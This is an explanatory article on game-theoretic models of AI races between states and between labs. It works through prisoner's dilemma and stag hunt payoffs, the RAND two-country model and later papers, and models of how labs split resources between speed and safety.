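# Game-Theoretic Models of AI Safety Regulation: How They Represent States and Labs, and What Their Assumptions Leave Out

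## What the models describe and the game theory they use

Game-theoretic models of AI safety regulation are small mathematical models of how governments, AI companies and regulators choose between speed and safety when each one's result depends on what the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry defines game theory as the study of how interacting choices produce outcomes relative to the choosers' preferences, including outcomes that none of them intended. An AI race could be such an outcome. A government or a lab (a company that develops frontier AI systems) may believe that rushing endangers everyone but rush anyway because it expects a rival to.

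In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the lab Anthropic, called for slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival labs voiced support. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from that episode in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They say the obstacle is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down. The models are meant to explain why a player who thinks AI is dangerous would still race, and to identify the conditions under which a regulation or an agreement would hold, meaning that the parties would still want to keep to it once it was in place.

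The players differ from model to model. In models of competition between states, the players are national governments, usually the United States and China, and each chooses how fast to run its AI programme. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) let each of two countries pick a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. In models of competition between labs, each lab chooses how much safety to give up for speed. Fudenberg and Koh let each of two firms set its speed at every moment, from a full pause to racing at full speed, and ask when profit alone would lead them to slow down. In models of a regulator and a lab, the regulator chooses a rule, a rate of inspection or a fine, and the lab chooses whether to comply. Much of the work on regulation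 doesn't include the regulator as a player and instead subtracts a penalty from the payoff of any player that cuts corners.

### The parts of a game

*Nash Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2004) defines a strategic game as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and each player's preferences over the combinations of all players' actions. The players interact through these preferences, since a lab's view of cutting its safety tests depends on whether its rival keeps testing or cuts too.

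Models also differ in when players choose and what they know. In a strategic game, each player chooses once, without knowing what the others have chosen. Game theorists call such moves simultaneous even if they happen at different times. For example, two governments that set their AI budgets months apart move simultaneously if the later one cannot find out what the earlier one decided. An action can be a conditional plan ("keep to the baseline pace unless the rival builds a larger data centre"), but the player cannot change the plan partway through. Models of inspection, or of a treaty with penalties, usually need an extensive game, in which players observe some of what has happened and revise their plans. Players may also not know one another's capabilities, payoffs or beliefs, which game theorists call incomplete information.

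This is a drastic simplification of two governments. Osborne (2002), in *An introduction to game theory*, says that models are more or less useful for a purpose, rather than right or wrong. For example, a traveller can assume the earth is flat when going from Florence to Venice, but not from Beijing to Havana.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game

Suppose that two countries each choose either to restrain their AI development or to race. The table below gives their payoffs, with country 1's first in each cell. Osborne uses the same numbers for the prisoner's dilemma, which he also applies to a nuclear arms race.

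| | Country 2 restrains | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 restrains** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Country 1 races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's best reply is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If country 2 restrains, country 1 gets 2 from restraint and 3 from racing. If country 2 races, country 1 gets 0 from restraint and 1 from racing. Racing is country 1's best reply either way, which makes it a dominant strategy. The same holds for country 2.

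In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Joint restraint is not an equilibrium, because either country could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by racing. Neither is an outcome where only one country races, because the restrained country could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by racing too. Joint racing is the only equilibrium, although both countries would prefer joint restraint. Countries can end up there without misjudging the danger, because the payoff of 1 may already include a grave risk of catastrophe and racing would still be each country's best reply.

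Now swap the 2s and the 3s.

| | Country 2 restrains | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Country 1 races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game, a variant of the "stag hunt". The name comes from Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag if they all keep to their posts, but are each tempted to chase a hare. Joint restraint is now an equilibrium, because a country that switched to racing would see its payoff drop from 3 to 2. Joint racing is still an equilibrium, because a country that restrained itself alone would drop from 1 to 0. The outcomes where only one country races are not equilibria, because either country would gain by matching the other.

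Osborne offers both tables as models of an arms race. They differ only in whether a country would rather arm alone or have neither side arm, and it may well prefer the latter if arming is expensive enough. That preference matters a great deal for an agreement on AI. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to restrain, with nothing to enforce it, has no effect, because each country would break it even if it were sure the other would keep it. In the coordination game, each country wants to keep the promise as long as it expects the other to, so the risk is that one comes to expect the other to arm. Calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma is therefore a claim about what governments want, which a theorem cannot establish.

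In Osborne's definition of equilibrium, each player does the best it can given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. He justifies the second condition mainly by assuming that players have played the game many times, against changing opponents, and have learned how a typical opponent behaves. This justification is weak for a race to build transformative AI, which may happen once, among a handful of players who know one another well. Players might instead work out one another's choices by reasoning from known preferences, but Osborne warns that this leads to a different answer in many games. The weak justification matters a lot for the coordination game, where a country's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, but hardly matters for the prisoner's dilemma, where racing is best whatever the country believes about its rival.

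### Preferences, beliefs and expected value

Modellers combine a country's preferences (how good each outcome is) with its beliefs (how likely each outcome is) by calculating expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. Let *p* be the probability that country 1 assigns to country 2 showing restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma above, restraint is worth 2*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, so racing is better by one point whatever *p* is. In the coordination game, restraint is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one half. Two governments with identical preferences can therefore make opposite choices in the coordination game if one trusts its rival to show restraint and the other does not.

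Beliefs about the technology work the same way. Suppose a lab values the gains from an early release at 100, counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000, and gets 0 if it waits. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, the release has an expected value of 100 − 50 = 50, and it goes ahead. At 15 percent, the expected value is 100 − 150 = −50, and it waits. But a lab that puts the chance at 5 percent and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 3,000 also gets −50. An outsider who only sees a lab hold back cannot tell whether it thinks a catastrophe is more likely or counts one as a greater loss. The difference matters to a regulator because new evidence about the danger can change a lab's belief, while a fine or a liability rule changes what an outcome is worth to it.

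### What a payoff means

In the simplest games, the numbers in a payoff table only rank outcomes and don't measure quantities such as money or welfare. Payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 therefore describe the same preferences as payoffs of 100, 0 and −2. Osborne suggests that "preference indicator function" would be a better name than "payoff function".

When outcomes are uncertain, ranking them is not enough to determine a player's choice. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, take the usual approach, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and assume that players have preferences over lotteries, represented by the expected value of the payoff function. The gaps between payoffs then matter, because they reflect which gambles a player would accept. If the payoff for joint restraint in the coordination game is 9 instead of 3, the ranking and the two equilibria stay the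 same. But the expected payoff is now 9*p* for restraint and *p* + 1 for racing, so a country restrains if it sees more than a one-in-eight chance that its rival will.

One tradition in economics treats payoffs as "revealed preferences", which an observer could infer from what players do. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, argues that choices cannot define payoffs in game theory, and that it is misleading to think of an experimental procedure that would discover them. If he is right, the payoffs in a model of an AI race are the modeller's assumptions about what governments or labs want, and a result deserves more trust if it holds across a wide range of payoff values.

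A payoff also does not imply selfishness, which Osborne calls a hypothesis that is not part of game theory. In one of his exercises, the numbers in the prisoner's dilemma stand for money, and each player also values the other's money, with a weight α. If the other player restrains, restraint is worth 2 + 2α and racing 3. If the other races, restraint is worth 3α and racing 1 + α. In both cases restraint is the better choice once α exceeds one half, and the dilemma disappears. Concern for others does not always remove the dilemma, though. A government may sincerely believe that the world would be safest if it, rather than its rival, built advanced AI first. It then ranks racing alone highest for humanity's sake, and if the rival believes the same about itself, the two can again face the payoffs in the first table.

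The theory requires a player's preferences to be consistent, so a player that prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* must prefer *a* to *c*. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *Game Theory*, write of decision-makers who pursue "well-defined exogenous objectives", where "exogenous" means that the objectives come from outside the model. These are strong assumptions for a state or a lab, because they mean that an organisation full of people who disagree has one ranking of outcomes and that nothing during the game changes it. Osborne admits that the theory of rational choice may fail badly when used to study attempts to change preferences, such as advertising.

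### Repeated games and evolutionary models

Players who meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other. Suppose two countries play the game in the prisoner's dilemma table every round, and both restrain until one of them races, after which both race for good. Suppose also that each country values a payoff in the next round at a fraction *d* of the same payoff now. Restraint forever is worth 2/(1 − *d*). Racing at once brings 3 now and 1 in every later round, for a total value of 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good when *d* is one half or more, so sufficiently patient countries can sustain it.

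The arrangement fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Both countries race in that round because they have no future cooperation to lose. Restraint in the round before then gains them nothing, so they race in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Abraham and colleagues also point out that the standard repeated game is a poor fit for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thought on most or all economic and military tasks. AGI arrives only once, and its arrival ends the game.

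Players in evolutionary models have no foresight. John Maynard Smith and George Price devised these models in 1973 to study contests between animals, and *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) describes how Han's group applies them to AI. Payoffs measure success, and successful strategies spread because other players copy them. A player with average payoff *a* compares itself with a randomly chosen player with average payoff *b* and copies that player's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(β(*a* − *b*))), where β sets how strongly the difference in payoffs affects copying. When β is 0, the probability is 50 percent whatever the payoffs. When β is 1, a player with a payoff of 1 copies a player with a payoff of 3 about 88 percent of the time.

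In Han's model of an AI race, developers choose in every round between safe work, which is slower and costs more, and unsafe work, which carries some probability of disaster. For some combinations of speed advantage and risk, safe work spreads without regulation. For others, unsafe work spreads and is also better for the group. Regulation has a problem to correct only in the region between these, where unsafe work spreads but the group would do better with safe work.

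### Where the models come from

This literature draws on two older bodies of work, one on rivalry between states and one on competition between firms. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950, during the nuclear arms race, and Thomas Schelling, Glenn Snyder and Robert Jervis later analysed how rival states lock themselves into situations that none can leave on its own. Osborne notes that, on the evidence, game theory did not influence American nuclear strategy. From 1979, economists, Glenn Loury among the earliest, modelled firms that compete to develop a new technology first, as in a patent race. Fudenberg and Koh observe that those models leave out the risk that research will cause a disaster for every competitor at once. AI race models include both the race for a prize and this shared risk. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl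 Shulman published an early one in 2016, in which teams skimp on safety to finish first, and Han's group followed with evolutionary versions from 2020. Many more models appeared in 2025 and 2026, including RAND's two-country model, several analyses of when cooperation between states would be stable, and Fudenberg and Koh's models of firms that watch and respond to each other's progress during the race.

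## How payoffs decide which game two states are playing

In their RAND model, Abraham and colleagues use four quantities to work out whether a country would rather race alone or have both sides hold back. The same quantities can be used to calculate how large a risk turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Models with similar components give quite different answers, mostly because they assume different things about what happens when a country holds back.

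### A prize for one country and a risk for both

In the one-shot version of the RAND model, exactly one of two countries is certain to build AGI. That country receives *A*, and the other receives *B*, which is smaller but still positive because the losing country can adopt what its rival has built. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, the shared harm from catastrophe, which covers misuse, loss of control and instability between great powers. A repeated version adds returns that the countries earn along the way.

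Country 1's expected payoffs are as follows, and country 2's mirror them.

| | Country 2 keeps to baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 keeps to baseline** | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

Suppose country 2 keeps to the baseline. By accelerating, country 1 raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, and coming first rather than second is worth *A* − *B*. Acceleration therefore adds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to its expected payoff and subtracts *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, country 1 accelerates and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, country 1 prefers to keep to the baseline too, and the game is a coordination game.

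Let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be 0.3. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and the gap between the prizes is 8, so the threshold for *c* is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. The table gives the payoffs for *c* below and above this threshold, with country 1's payoff first.

| Outcome | *c* = 1 | *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to baseline | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Only country 1 accelerates | 6.6, 3.4 | 5.6, 2.4 |
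| Only country 2 accelerates | 3.4, 6.6 | 2.4, 5.6 |
| Both accelerate | 5, 5 | 4, 4 |

When *c* is 1, accelerating alone raises a country's payoff from 6 to 6.6, so joint restraint is not an equilibrium. When *c* is 2, accelerating alone lowers the payoff to 5.6, and joint restraint is an equilibrium. The threshold is 1.6, which a catastrophe that lowered each country's payoff by 100 would reach at a probability of only 1.6 percent.

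Joint acceleration is an equilibrium in both columns, whatever the value of *c*. If country 2 accelerates, country 1 loses *c* whether or not it accelerates too. Its payoff is 6 − *c* if it accelerates and 4.4 − *c* if it doesn't, so accelerating is better by 1.6.

Country 1 may therefore accelerate even when *c* is above the threshold. Let *p* again be the probability country 1 assigns to its rival holding back. Accelerating gains country 1 the same 1.6 whatever the rival does, and reduces its payoff by *c* only if the rival would have held back, so the expected net gain is 1.6 − *pc*. If *c* is 2, country 1 should hold back only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will too. If *c* is 16, it needs to be only more than 10 percent sure. Two countries that have only just come to see the risk as larger than the prize would still need to trust each other a great deal to hold back.

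Both states would also need to see it that way. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries face the same payoffs and perceive them alike, and they leave asymmetric payoffs for later work. The table shows what would happen in the simplest case, where *c* is 1 for country 1 and 2 for country 2. Country 1, which is less worried about catastrophe, accelerates whatever country 2 does, and country 2's best reply is to accelerate as well.

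The other quantities matter just as much as *c*. If acceleration added only 10 points of probability instead of 20, the threshold would drop to 0.8, and a *c* of 1 would be enough for a coordination game. Raising *B* from 2 to 6 would have the same effect. If *B* were larger than *A*, so that a country did better by letting the rival go first and copying it, neither country would have any reason to accelerate.

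### When neither country has to build

In the RAND model, somebody always builds AGI, and if both countries keep to the baseline, their payoffs include no loss from catastrophe. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, drops both assumptions. It responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence cannot work for AGI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

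Each side in the post either builds artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, or pauses. If neither builds, both get 0. If one side builds first and keeps control of its system, it gains *W* and its rival loses *W*. With probability *q* the side that builds first loses control, and then both sides get *D*, a large negative number. If both build, each is equally likely to be first, so the possible gain and loss cancel out and each side expects *qD*.

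| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0 | −(1 − *q*)*W* + *qD* |
| **Build** | (1 − *q*)*W* + *qD* | *qD* |

Building is again the best reply to building, this time by (1 − *q*)*W*. Against a rival that pauses, building is worth more than 0 only if (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *q*|*D*|, where |*D*| is the size of the loss. Rearranging gives the crossover probability:

*q* = *W* / (*W* + |*D*|)

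The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the probability of doom is below the crossover and a stag hunt when it is above. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. Ash's figure of 50 percent is right only for someone who thinks doom is exactly as bad as winning is good.

With *W* at 10 and *D* at −90, a 5 percent chance of doom makes building alone worth 9.5 − 4.5 = 5, so each side would break an agreement to pause. At 20 percent, building alone is worth 8 − 18 = −10, and each side would keep the agreement if it expected the other to.

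The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race. The author concludes that fear of losing can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct, but the fear still affects how confident a side must be in its rival to pause. In the 20 percent example, a side should pause if it is more than 44 percent sure that its rival will. If the harm from losing were 50 instead of 10, it would need to be about 71 percent sure.

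If doom is ten times as bad as winning is good, the crossover here is about 9 percent, compared with 1.6 percent in the RAND example. In the RAND model, a country that keeps to the baseline still has an even chance of the prize, and accelerating adds only 20 percentage points. In the post, a country that pauses while its rival also pauses gives up the prize entirely, so the danger must be greater for pausing to be worthwhile.

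The author notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10 percent or more, and concludes that, by their own estimates, cooperation with China should be possible in game-theoretic terms. This conclusion requires assumptions about *W* and *D* as well as *q*. One commenter on the post objected that a leader who expects ASI to cure ageing could value winning about as much as avoiding doom, which would push the crossover back towards 50 percent.

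### When pausing alone is rational

In both models so far, a country that is sure its rival will race should race too. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find conditions under which such a country should pause anyway.

Each of their two states either races to build ASI or pauses to make it safe. A safe win is worth 1, and in a catastrophe both states lose *C*, which can be greater than 1. (In the 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the loss from a disaster could not exceed the value of a safe win.) A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *v*, where *v* is the winner's advantage and runs from 0, when the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, when the winner takes everything. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

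The remaining two quantities, the capability gap Δ and technological uncertainty σ, determine each state's chance of winning. When both states make the same choice, the leading state wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half if they are level. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). If the states are level and σ is 0.1, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

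These quantities determine which of four "worlds" the states are in. The worlds differ in which pairs of choices are equilibria. The ranges in the table follow from the paper's formulas for a winner-takes-all race with σ = 0.1.

| World | Equilibrium | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Equal states, *C* below 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | Equal states, *C* between 1.6 and 8.9 |
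| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Equal states, *C* above 8.9 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Leader ahead by 0.2, *C* between 1.4 and 3.6 |

Preemption and Trust correspond roughly to the two halves of the RAND model. In Safe Harmony, a state pauses even if it knows that its rival is racing. Pausing can still reduce the danger, because the danger depends on who wins, and a careful state may still win. If two equal states both race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. If one pauses, it still wins 18 percent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 12.3 percent. When *C* is large enough, that reduction is worth more to the state than the chance of victory it gives up.

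Subversion arises only when the states are unequal. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and *C* is 2. The leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. If it pauses while the laggard races, it still wins 62 percent of the time, which is high enough for it to choose caution. When the leader pauses, the laggard wins 12 percent of the time if it also pauses but 38 percent if it races, so it takes the risk of racing.

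Roussel and colleagues present this as a case for a moratorium on ASI, but when both states pause in their model, one of them still wins by building ASI safely. The payoffs describe two careful programmes, much like the RAND baseline, and include no outcome in which ASI is never built. A government that thought careful development was still dangerous, or was not sure ASI could ever be made safe, would need a different model.

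The paper also reports that a pause is easier to sustain when σ is higher. In the formulas, this is because a higher σ makes racing less effective. At a σ of 0.2, if one of two equal states races and the other doesn't, the racing state has a 68 percent chance of winning instead of 82 percent. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible, but the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always wins. The finding therefore shows only that states have less reason to race if cutting safety gives them only a small lead.

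### When the shared ruin cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the much bleaker result that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when countries deploy AGI. In this model, the countries are already racing, and each has to decide whether to deploy first or let its rival do so.

In the winner-takes-all case, the country that deploys first pays an investment cost *I* and gains *V*, the value of AGI, if the system is safe. The follower gains nothing. The system is unsafe with probability *q*, in which case both countries lose |*D*|. The leader's expected payoff is therefore (1 − *q*)*V* − *q*|*D*| − *I*, and the follower's is −*q*|*D*|. The term −*q*|*D*| appears in both payoffs and cancels, so leading is better whenever (1 − *q*)*V* is greater than *I*.

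Suppose AGI is worth 10, deployment costs 1, and there is a 20 percent chance of ruin, which would mean a loss of 100 for each country. The leader expects 8 − 20 − 1 = −13, and the follower expects −20. Each country would rather lead than follow, even though it expects a heavy loss either way. If the loss from ruin doubles, the expected payoffs fall to −33 and −40, and leading is still better by 7.

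Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". With the numbers above, countries want to deploy first once AGI is worth more than 1.25, but deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only above 26.25. If the loss from ruin doubles, the lower limit stays at 1.25 and the upper one rises to 51.25. A greater loss therefore doesn't change the value at which countries want to deploy first, but it widens the range in which deployment has a negative expected value for the leader.

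Tan also considers countries that each believe their own safety work is better than their rival's. The ruin terms then no longer cancel, and the difference gives each country a reason to race. If a country puts the chance of ruin at 20 percent for its own system and 30 percent for its rival's, leading reduces its expected loss by 10, in addition to winning it the prize. This incentive to lead grows with the severity of the catastrophe.

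He concludes that a "warning shot", meaning a disaster short of extinction, would not slow the race unless it led to new rules that changed the payoffs. He also thinks voluntary agreements to pause are unlikely to work.

### Why the results conflict

The cancellation that Tan finds is already in the RAND model. When country 2 accelerates, country 1 compares 6 − *c* with 4.4 − *c*, so *c* does not affect its choice. Abraham and colleagues get a coordination game because they also ask what country 1 should do if country 2 holds back, whereas Tan assumes that the rival will accelerate. He describes the RAND model as one of the period before the race begins, and his own as one in which the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred".

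If the deployment cost is zero, Tan's leader expects a loss exactly when *q*|*D*| is greater than (1 − *q*)*V*. The August post's game becomes a stag hunt under the same condition, with *W* in place of *V*. The same payoffs therefore put two countries in both Tan's suicide region and the post's region where a pause could hold. In the example above, a country would get 0 instead of −13 or −20 if nobody deployed, but that outcome also depends on its rival.

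An agreement to pause could therefore work in the suicide region without changing any payoffs, as long as each country believed the other would keep it. Tan nearly concedes this when he considers monitoring. He writes that a country that knew its rival could not deploy for a long time would go back to asking whether deployment was worth the risk at all.

The models also differ on whether one country's restraint makes the world any safer while its rival races. In the RAND model it does not, because both countries lose *c* if either accelerates, even if the careful one comes first. In Roussel and colleagues' model, they lose it only if an accelerated programme wins. Under that rule, with the numbers used earlier, a country that keeps to the baseline against an accelerating rival gets 4.4 − 0.7*c*, because the rival wins 70 percent of the time. If both accelerate, each still gets 6 − *c*. Restraint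 is the better reply to acceleration when 0.3*c* is greater than 1.6, or *c* is above about 5.3. Changing only the rule for who causes the risk therefore creates a range of *c* in which both countries hold back whatever they expect of each other.

Something similar happens if two accelerated programmes are more dangerous than one, which Abraham and colleagues mention but do not analyse. If the second programme adds more than 1.6 to the shared cost, a state's best reply to the other's acceleration is to stay out of the race.

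| Model | If both hold back | Does holding back alone reduce the risk? | Best reply to a racing rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | One country builds AGI at no catastrophe cost | No | Race |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | Nobody builds | No | Race |
| Roussel and colleagues | One country builds ASI safely | Yes | Pause, if *C* is high enough |
| Tan | Left out of the comparison | Not if both are equally careful | Race |

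Which row fits a real race depends partly on the kind of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues' rule fits better if the main danger is that the first superintelligence escapes control, and if that system can stop any later one, because the careful country then reduces the risk by winning. The RAND rule fits better if a reckless programme can cause a disaster without finishing first, for example by helping someone make a weapon.

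Which game two states are playing also depends on whether a rival's decision to race is already settled. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give an example in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of ASI if it builds it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build ASI if the United States does not. It considers these outcomes equally bad. A state that cares only about its own survival would then build, but an agreement that lowered the chance of China building ASI to below 10 percent would reverse the choice. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue more generally that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but that this certainty is implausible and that a state can influence what its opponent does.

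### How solid the inputs are

Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent risk on surveys of AI researchers. They cite a median estimate of around 5 percent for human extinction, and a survey of over 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes that bad. An older survey found a combined 31 percent for bad or extremely bad outcomes. Their 15 percent figure is a judgement that falls among these estimates.

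Another problem with the surveys is that they don't measure how much more dangerous racing is than pausing, which the model requires. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report on using AI chips to verify agreements, Aarne and Petrie (2025) start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers and point out that its answers allow for the possibility that countries coordinate. They reason that the risk without coordination must be higher than the survey's median of 5 percent, and settle on at least 10 percent. Roussel and colleagues assign all of their 15 percent risk to racing and none to pausing.

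Raising the assumed risk from racing moves the model's two thresholds for *C* in opposite directions. For two equal states with σ at 0.1, a mutual pause becomes an equilibrium at a *C* of 2.9 if the risk is 5 percent, 1.6 if it is 15 percent and 0.6 if it is 30 percent. This drop is expected, since a more dangerous race is easier to give up. But the *C* at which a state should pause alone rises from 5.2 to 8.9 to 21.3. The model uses one number for both the danger of racing and the speed gained by racing, so a state that pauses alone in a more dangerous race has almost no chance of winning. Nothing in the surveys supports that link, and Safe Harmony depends heavily on it.

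Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, which would move states towards the worlds where a pause holds. The government actions they cite are from 2023 and 2024, including an American executive order on AI safety and a declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the American AI Action Plan of 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. A government can worry more about catastrophe and also value winning more, and the models' results depend on the balance between the two.

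There is even less evidence about the size of the prize. Tan assumes that the follower gets approximately nothing, because the first country to control AGI will dominate every other militarily and economically. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning the race would provide this "decisive strategic advantage", Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for complete world domination. If it wouldn't, the losers might catch up in time, and losing would be much less frightening. In the RAND model, that would raise *B* and lower the threshold for cooperation. In Tan's model, a state has no reason to move first if the follower can expect half of the prize.

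Katzke and Futerman set out what would have to be true for ASI to give a decisive military advantage. Capabilities would have to jump very quickly, since rivals could match a gradual improvement or see it coming and intervene. ASI would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because the winner could not dominate a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. They argue that these same conditions make the race more dangerous, not that the conditions will fail to hold. A very rapid jump leaves little time to develop methods of control, and a nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack the project before it is finished.

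If they are right, *A* and *c* rise together, whereas Abraham and colleagues treat them as independent. In the numerical example, each extra point of *A* raises the threshold by 0.2. If it also raises the catastrophe cost *c* by more than 0.2, a bigger prize moves the countries towards a coordination game. Someone who argues for racing because the winner will dominate the world therefore has to show that the catastrophe cost rises more slowly than the threshold.

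Even a decisive advantage may be worth less to some governments than to others. Aarne and Petrie set the value of keeping an agreement at 1 and compare the value of winning to it. If states valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount, winning might be worth anywhere from 2 to 10. If states mostly wanted to keep what they have, it would be worth little more than 1. Aarne and Petrie choose 1.5 and count both defeat and catastrophe as 0. With a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a state should keep the agreement unless it has at least a 74 percent chance of winning after breaking it. That threshold falls to 56 percent if winning is worth 2, and to 11 percent if it is worth 10.

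## How models represent a lab's choice between speed and safety

Most models of rival states treat racing as a single decision, while models of labs represent how a lab divides its limited money and computing power ("compute") between getting ahead and safety. A modeller can then ask how that split changes when another lab joins the race or when compute gets cheaper.

### What labs want

Most of these models give a lab a prize for coming first. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), the winner gets 1 and the others get 0. Every lab pays for its compute and bears a cost if anyone causes a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh instead give each firm a stream of profits that a disaster would end permanently. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) combines the two approaches. Each lab has a business that is worth something if no catastrophe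 happens, and one lab also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much as that business.

These labs usually weigh only their own losses from a catastrophe. Gan leaves out benefits to customers and any losses beyond the labs' own stakes. The pace he calculates for labs acting together is therefore the best pace for the labs, and the public might want a slower one.

### A worked example

Suppose several labs have equal budgets. A lab's chance of building AGI first is its share of the labs' total spending on speed. If it wins, the chance that its AGI causes a disaster equals the fraction of its budget it spent on speed, so a lab that spends 20 percent on speed runs a 20 percent risk. A lab's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if another lab wins without a disaster, and −1 if any lab causes a disaster.

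A lab with no rivals will come first anyway. It spends a token amount on speed and nearly everything on safety. Now add one rival. If the lab spends a fraction *x* of its budget on speed and the rival spends *y*, the lab's expected payoff is

[*x*(1 − *x*) − *x*² − *y*²] / (*x* + *y*)

The first term is the chance of winning safely, and the other two account for disasters that the lab or its rival might cause. If both labs spend 10 percent of their budgets on speed, each has an expected payoff of 0.35. But either could get 0.38 by raising its own share to 16 percent, and the other would respond. They stop adjusting only when both spend 20 percent, where each has an expected payoff of 0.2. Adding one rival cuts the first lab's safety spending from nearly all of its budget to 80 percent.

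With *N* labs, each spends (*N* − 1)/(3*N* − 1) of its budget on speed.

| Labs | Share spent on safety | Chance of disaster | Each lab's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0 | Nearly 1 |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 73% | 27% | −0.09 |

In these models, each lab spends less on safety when it has more rivals, because cutting safety raises its chance of winning and that chance has more room to rise. If the labs are evenly matched, a lab starts with a one-half chance against one rival but only a one-quarter chance against three. A lab's own carelessness also does harm only if that lab wins, which is less likely when it has more rivals.

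### Racing for something with negative expected value

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn analyse a fuller model of this kind in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). Their abstract and a summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of them work, describe the results in words rather than formulas. The example above is much simpler and its numbers don't come from their paper, but it shows how results like these can arise.

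Their firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. Splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts some of it from safety to speed. In the example, with 100 units of resources in total, two firms together put 20 into speed, three put in 25 and four put in 27.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that labs' expected payoff from achieving AGI is positive below a critical market size and negative above it, yet labs still race above it. In the example, the critical size is three labs. With four labs, each has a one-in-four chance of winning a prize that is safe only 73 percent of the time and faces a 27 percent chance of disaster, so it expects to lose 0.09. All four would be better off if nobody built AGI.

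No lab gains by leaving, though. If one lab quit and the other three carried on, the risk of disaster would be 25 percent, and the lab that quit would bear it with no chance of the prize. It would expect to lose 0.25 by quitting, compared with 0.09 by staying. Dziuda gives the same reason in the Harris School of Public Policy summary, saying that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they were in the market, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

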